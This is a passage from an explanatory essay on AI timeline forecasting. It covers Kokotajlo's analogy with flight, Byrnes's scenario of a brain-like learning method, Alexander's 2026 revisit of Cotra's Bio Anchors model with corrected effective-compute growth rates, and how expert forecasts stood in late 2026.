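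Kokotajlo compared this with flight. In 1900 a sceptic could have pointed out, correctly, that birds flap, that they sense and respond to tiny currents of air, and that nobody knew how some of them soar for hours without flapping. The Wright brothers still flew three years later. Kokotajlo guessed that what mattered most was an engine's power-to-weight ratio. He had an assistant collect the data, which showed that engines caught up with bird muscle at about the time people first flew.

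In the same way, he argued, extra computation could make up for a crude design. Training a larger network for longer increases the number of designs that work, so researchers need fewer insights to find one. Some designs would still fail. A sceptic therefore has to name a feature of the brain that AI needs and explain why researchers won't reproduce it soon after they have enough computation. Kokotajlo thought sample efficiency was the best candidate.

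One of Kokotajlo's examples was a simple aircraft with a powerful engine and rotors above a low centre of gravity. He thought the low centre of gravity would keep it stable. Readers pointed out that it wouldn't, so the engine could lift the aircraft but not keep it level. Kokotajlo admitted the mistake and said it made him take more seriously the possibility that AI researchers are also missing important insights.

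One invention can't show how often brute force replaces clever design. Flight also had a clear test of success, since anyone could see whether a machine stayed up. Kokotajlo himself called the comparison weak evidence for short timelines. It works better as a reply to people who treat the brain's complexity as proof that AI is far away.

### If somebody found the brain's learning method

Byrnes expected researchers to copy the brain's learning method, which would make the lifetime estimate much more relevant. He asked what would follow if that method were very different from today's neural networks, simple enough for people to understand, and still undiscovered. He did not fully believe these assumptions, but he used them to test Cotra's reasons for giving the lifetime estimate only 5% weight.

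Cotra's main reason does not apply under these assumptions. Companies could not have trained such a system already, however much money they had, because nobody knew the method. Her argument that networks need far more data than people does not apply either, since a machine that learns the way a brain does should need about as much data.

Byrnes also rejected the multiplication by 1,000. Joseph Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is already an estimate of what a computer would need to do the brain's work, so the extra factor counts computers' inefficiency twice. He thought the true factor was well below one, because a programmer could write the brain's method for a chip without simulating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers much faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication.

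Under these assumptions, Byrnes gave at least a 25% chance that training would cost less than $10 million, and that widely used systems would exist within ten years of the discovery. Computation is no longer the obstacle in this scenario, since Llama 3.1's training in 2024 already used 38 times the lifetime figure. The date would depend almost entirely on when somebody finds the method, which can't be predicted from growth in computation, though that growth does allow more experiments.

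### What had happened by 2026

Alexander returned to Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He thinks the report was right that computation would drive progress and that companies would spend vast sums on it. But by then most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. Alexander asked why a model with good assumptions had given such a late date.

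His answer relies on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked the growth rates that Cotra and Tom Davidson used for effective compute against data from Epoch AI. Davidson's 2023 version of the model let AI speed up its own development. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the gains from better methods. Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

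Computation actually grew by a factor of 3.6 each year, and methods became about 3.0 times as efficient. (By coincidence, the forecasters had expected the same factor of 3.6 from computation and methods together.) They had expected methods to improve by a factor of only 1.3 a year, and this error accounts for a factor of about 2.3 in the gap between actual and expected growth. The remaining factor of 1.3 came from computation growing faster than expected, partly because companies made their training runs longer.

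Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. Her main source found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a goal nobody has reached yet. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious gains. Even the AlexNet rate, without her adjustment, would have been too slow.

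Small differences in a yearly rate have large effects over a long period. Alexander says the model had about 12 orders of magnitude to cross, a trillion-fold increase in effective compute. At the two growth rates, this takes

log(10^12) ÷ log(3.6) ≈ 22 years

log(10^12) ÷ log(10.7) ≈ 12 years.

Starting in 2020, the slower rate reaches the goal in about 2042 and the faster one in about 2032. Cotra's date was later than 2042 because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. Davidson's model gave a median of 2043, but the date moved to 2030 when Crox put the measured rates into it.

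The faster rate also makes the choice of anchor less important. If methods kept improving threefold a year until late 2026, they would be about 730 times as efficient as in 2020. GPT-6 Astra's reported training compute of nearly 10^27 FLOP would then be equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, just below Cotra's short-horizon estimate. If effective compute then grew 10.7-fold a year, it would reach 10^33 FLOP by about 2030, 10^36 by about 2033, and the evolution anchor's 10^41 by about 2037.

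These dates assume that growth won't slow down, but it probably will once spending stops rising so fast. Progress in methods may also be less steady than a single average suggests. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticised Cotra's model for treating such rates as fixed numbers, which made it too confident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median in 2026.

Alexander presents the corrected date of 2030 as a success for the method because it matches what many people in the field now expect. But those people have watched the same trends, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Cotra's original median of 2052 had also matched the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus.

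One of Alexander's critics on LessWrong argued that even long, careful calculations can't produce a good answer if the starting figures have no connection to AI. Alexander had pointed out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that using only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the date. The critic replied that averaging helps when several methods measure the same thing with some error, but not when some of them measure something irrelevant.

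They also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's new approach had arrived. From about 2024, companies made models much more capable by letting them reason at length before answering, which uses more inference compute. Alexander thought this was too small a change to count. The critic thought it explained much of the recent progress and was the kind of surprise Yudkowsky had predicted. Another reader answered that long reasoning soon becomes too expensive, so training still matters more.

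Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, because better methods reduced the computation needed much faster than Cotra assumed. He was less accurate about how this would happen. He suspected that a brain-sized version of the GPT design of the time would soon stop improving, at a level not far beyond GPT-3. Companies have since gone much further with transformers, although they added reinforcement learning and long reasoning. His argument also gave no way to calculate a date, whereas Crox could correct Cotra's model because it stated each growth rate separately.

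### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

By then the most prominent forecasts that AI would arrive soon no longer relied on estimates of the brain's computation. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project based its dates mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. All the authors thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

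The Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records of prediction, when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

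The institute polled its panel in April and May, before models made rapid progress on ARC's third version, so some of the panel might now give earlier dates. The AI Futures Project thought AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks might arrive more than 20 years before the panel's date, and different definitions can't explain most of that gap. The panel's standard of "every occupation" is demanding, since a single job that depends on months of learning could delay the result by years, but beating top experts at virtually all tasks is demanding too.

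Some researchers expect a longer wait because they think current systems lack an important ability. In his October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy put AGI about a decade away, partly because models can't keep learning as they work. A month later Ilya Sutskever guessed that it would take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person. Iris van Rooij and her colleagues don't expect a humanlike mind within decades, and in 2019 Robin Hanson estimated that the wait would be at least a century.

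More effective compute might produce the missing abilities, as it produced many that sceptics thought would need new ideas. If it doesn't, the arrival date depends on how soon somebody discovers how to produce them. The AI Futures Project expects automated researchers to arrive before AI that can do nearly everything, in which case they could help make that discovery. For the project's dates to be right, systems that still learn poorly on the job would have to be good enough at research to find out how to learn better.
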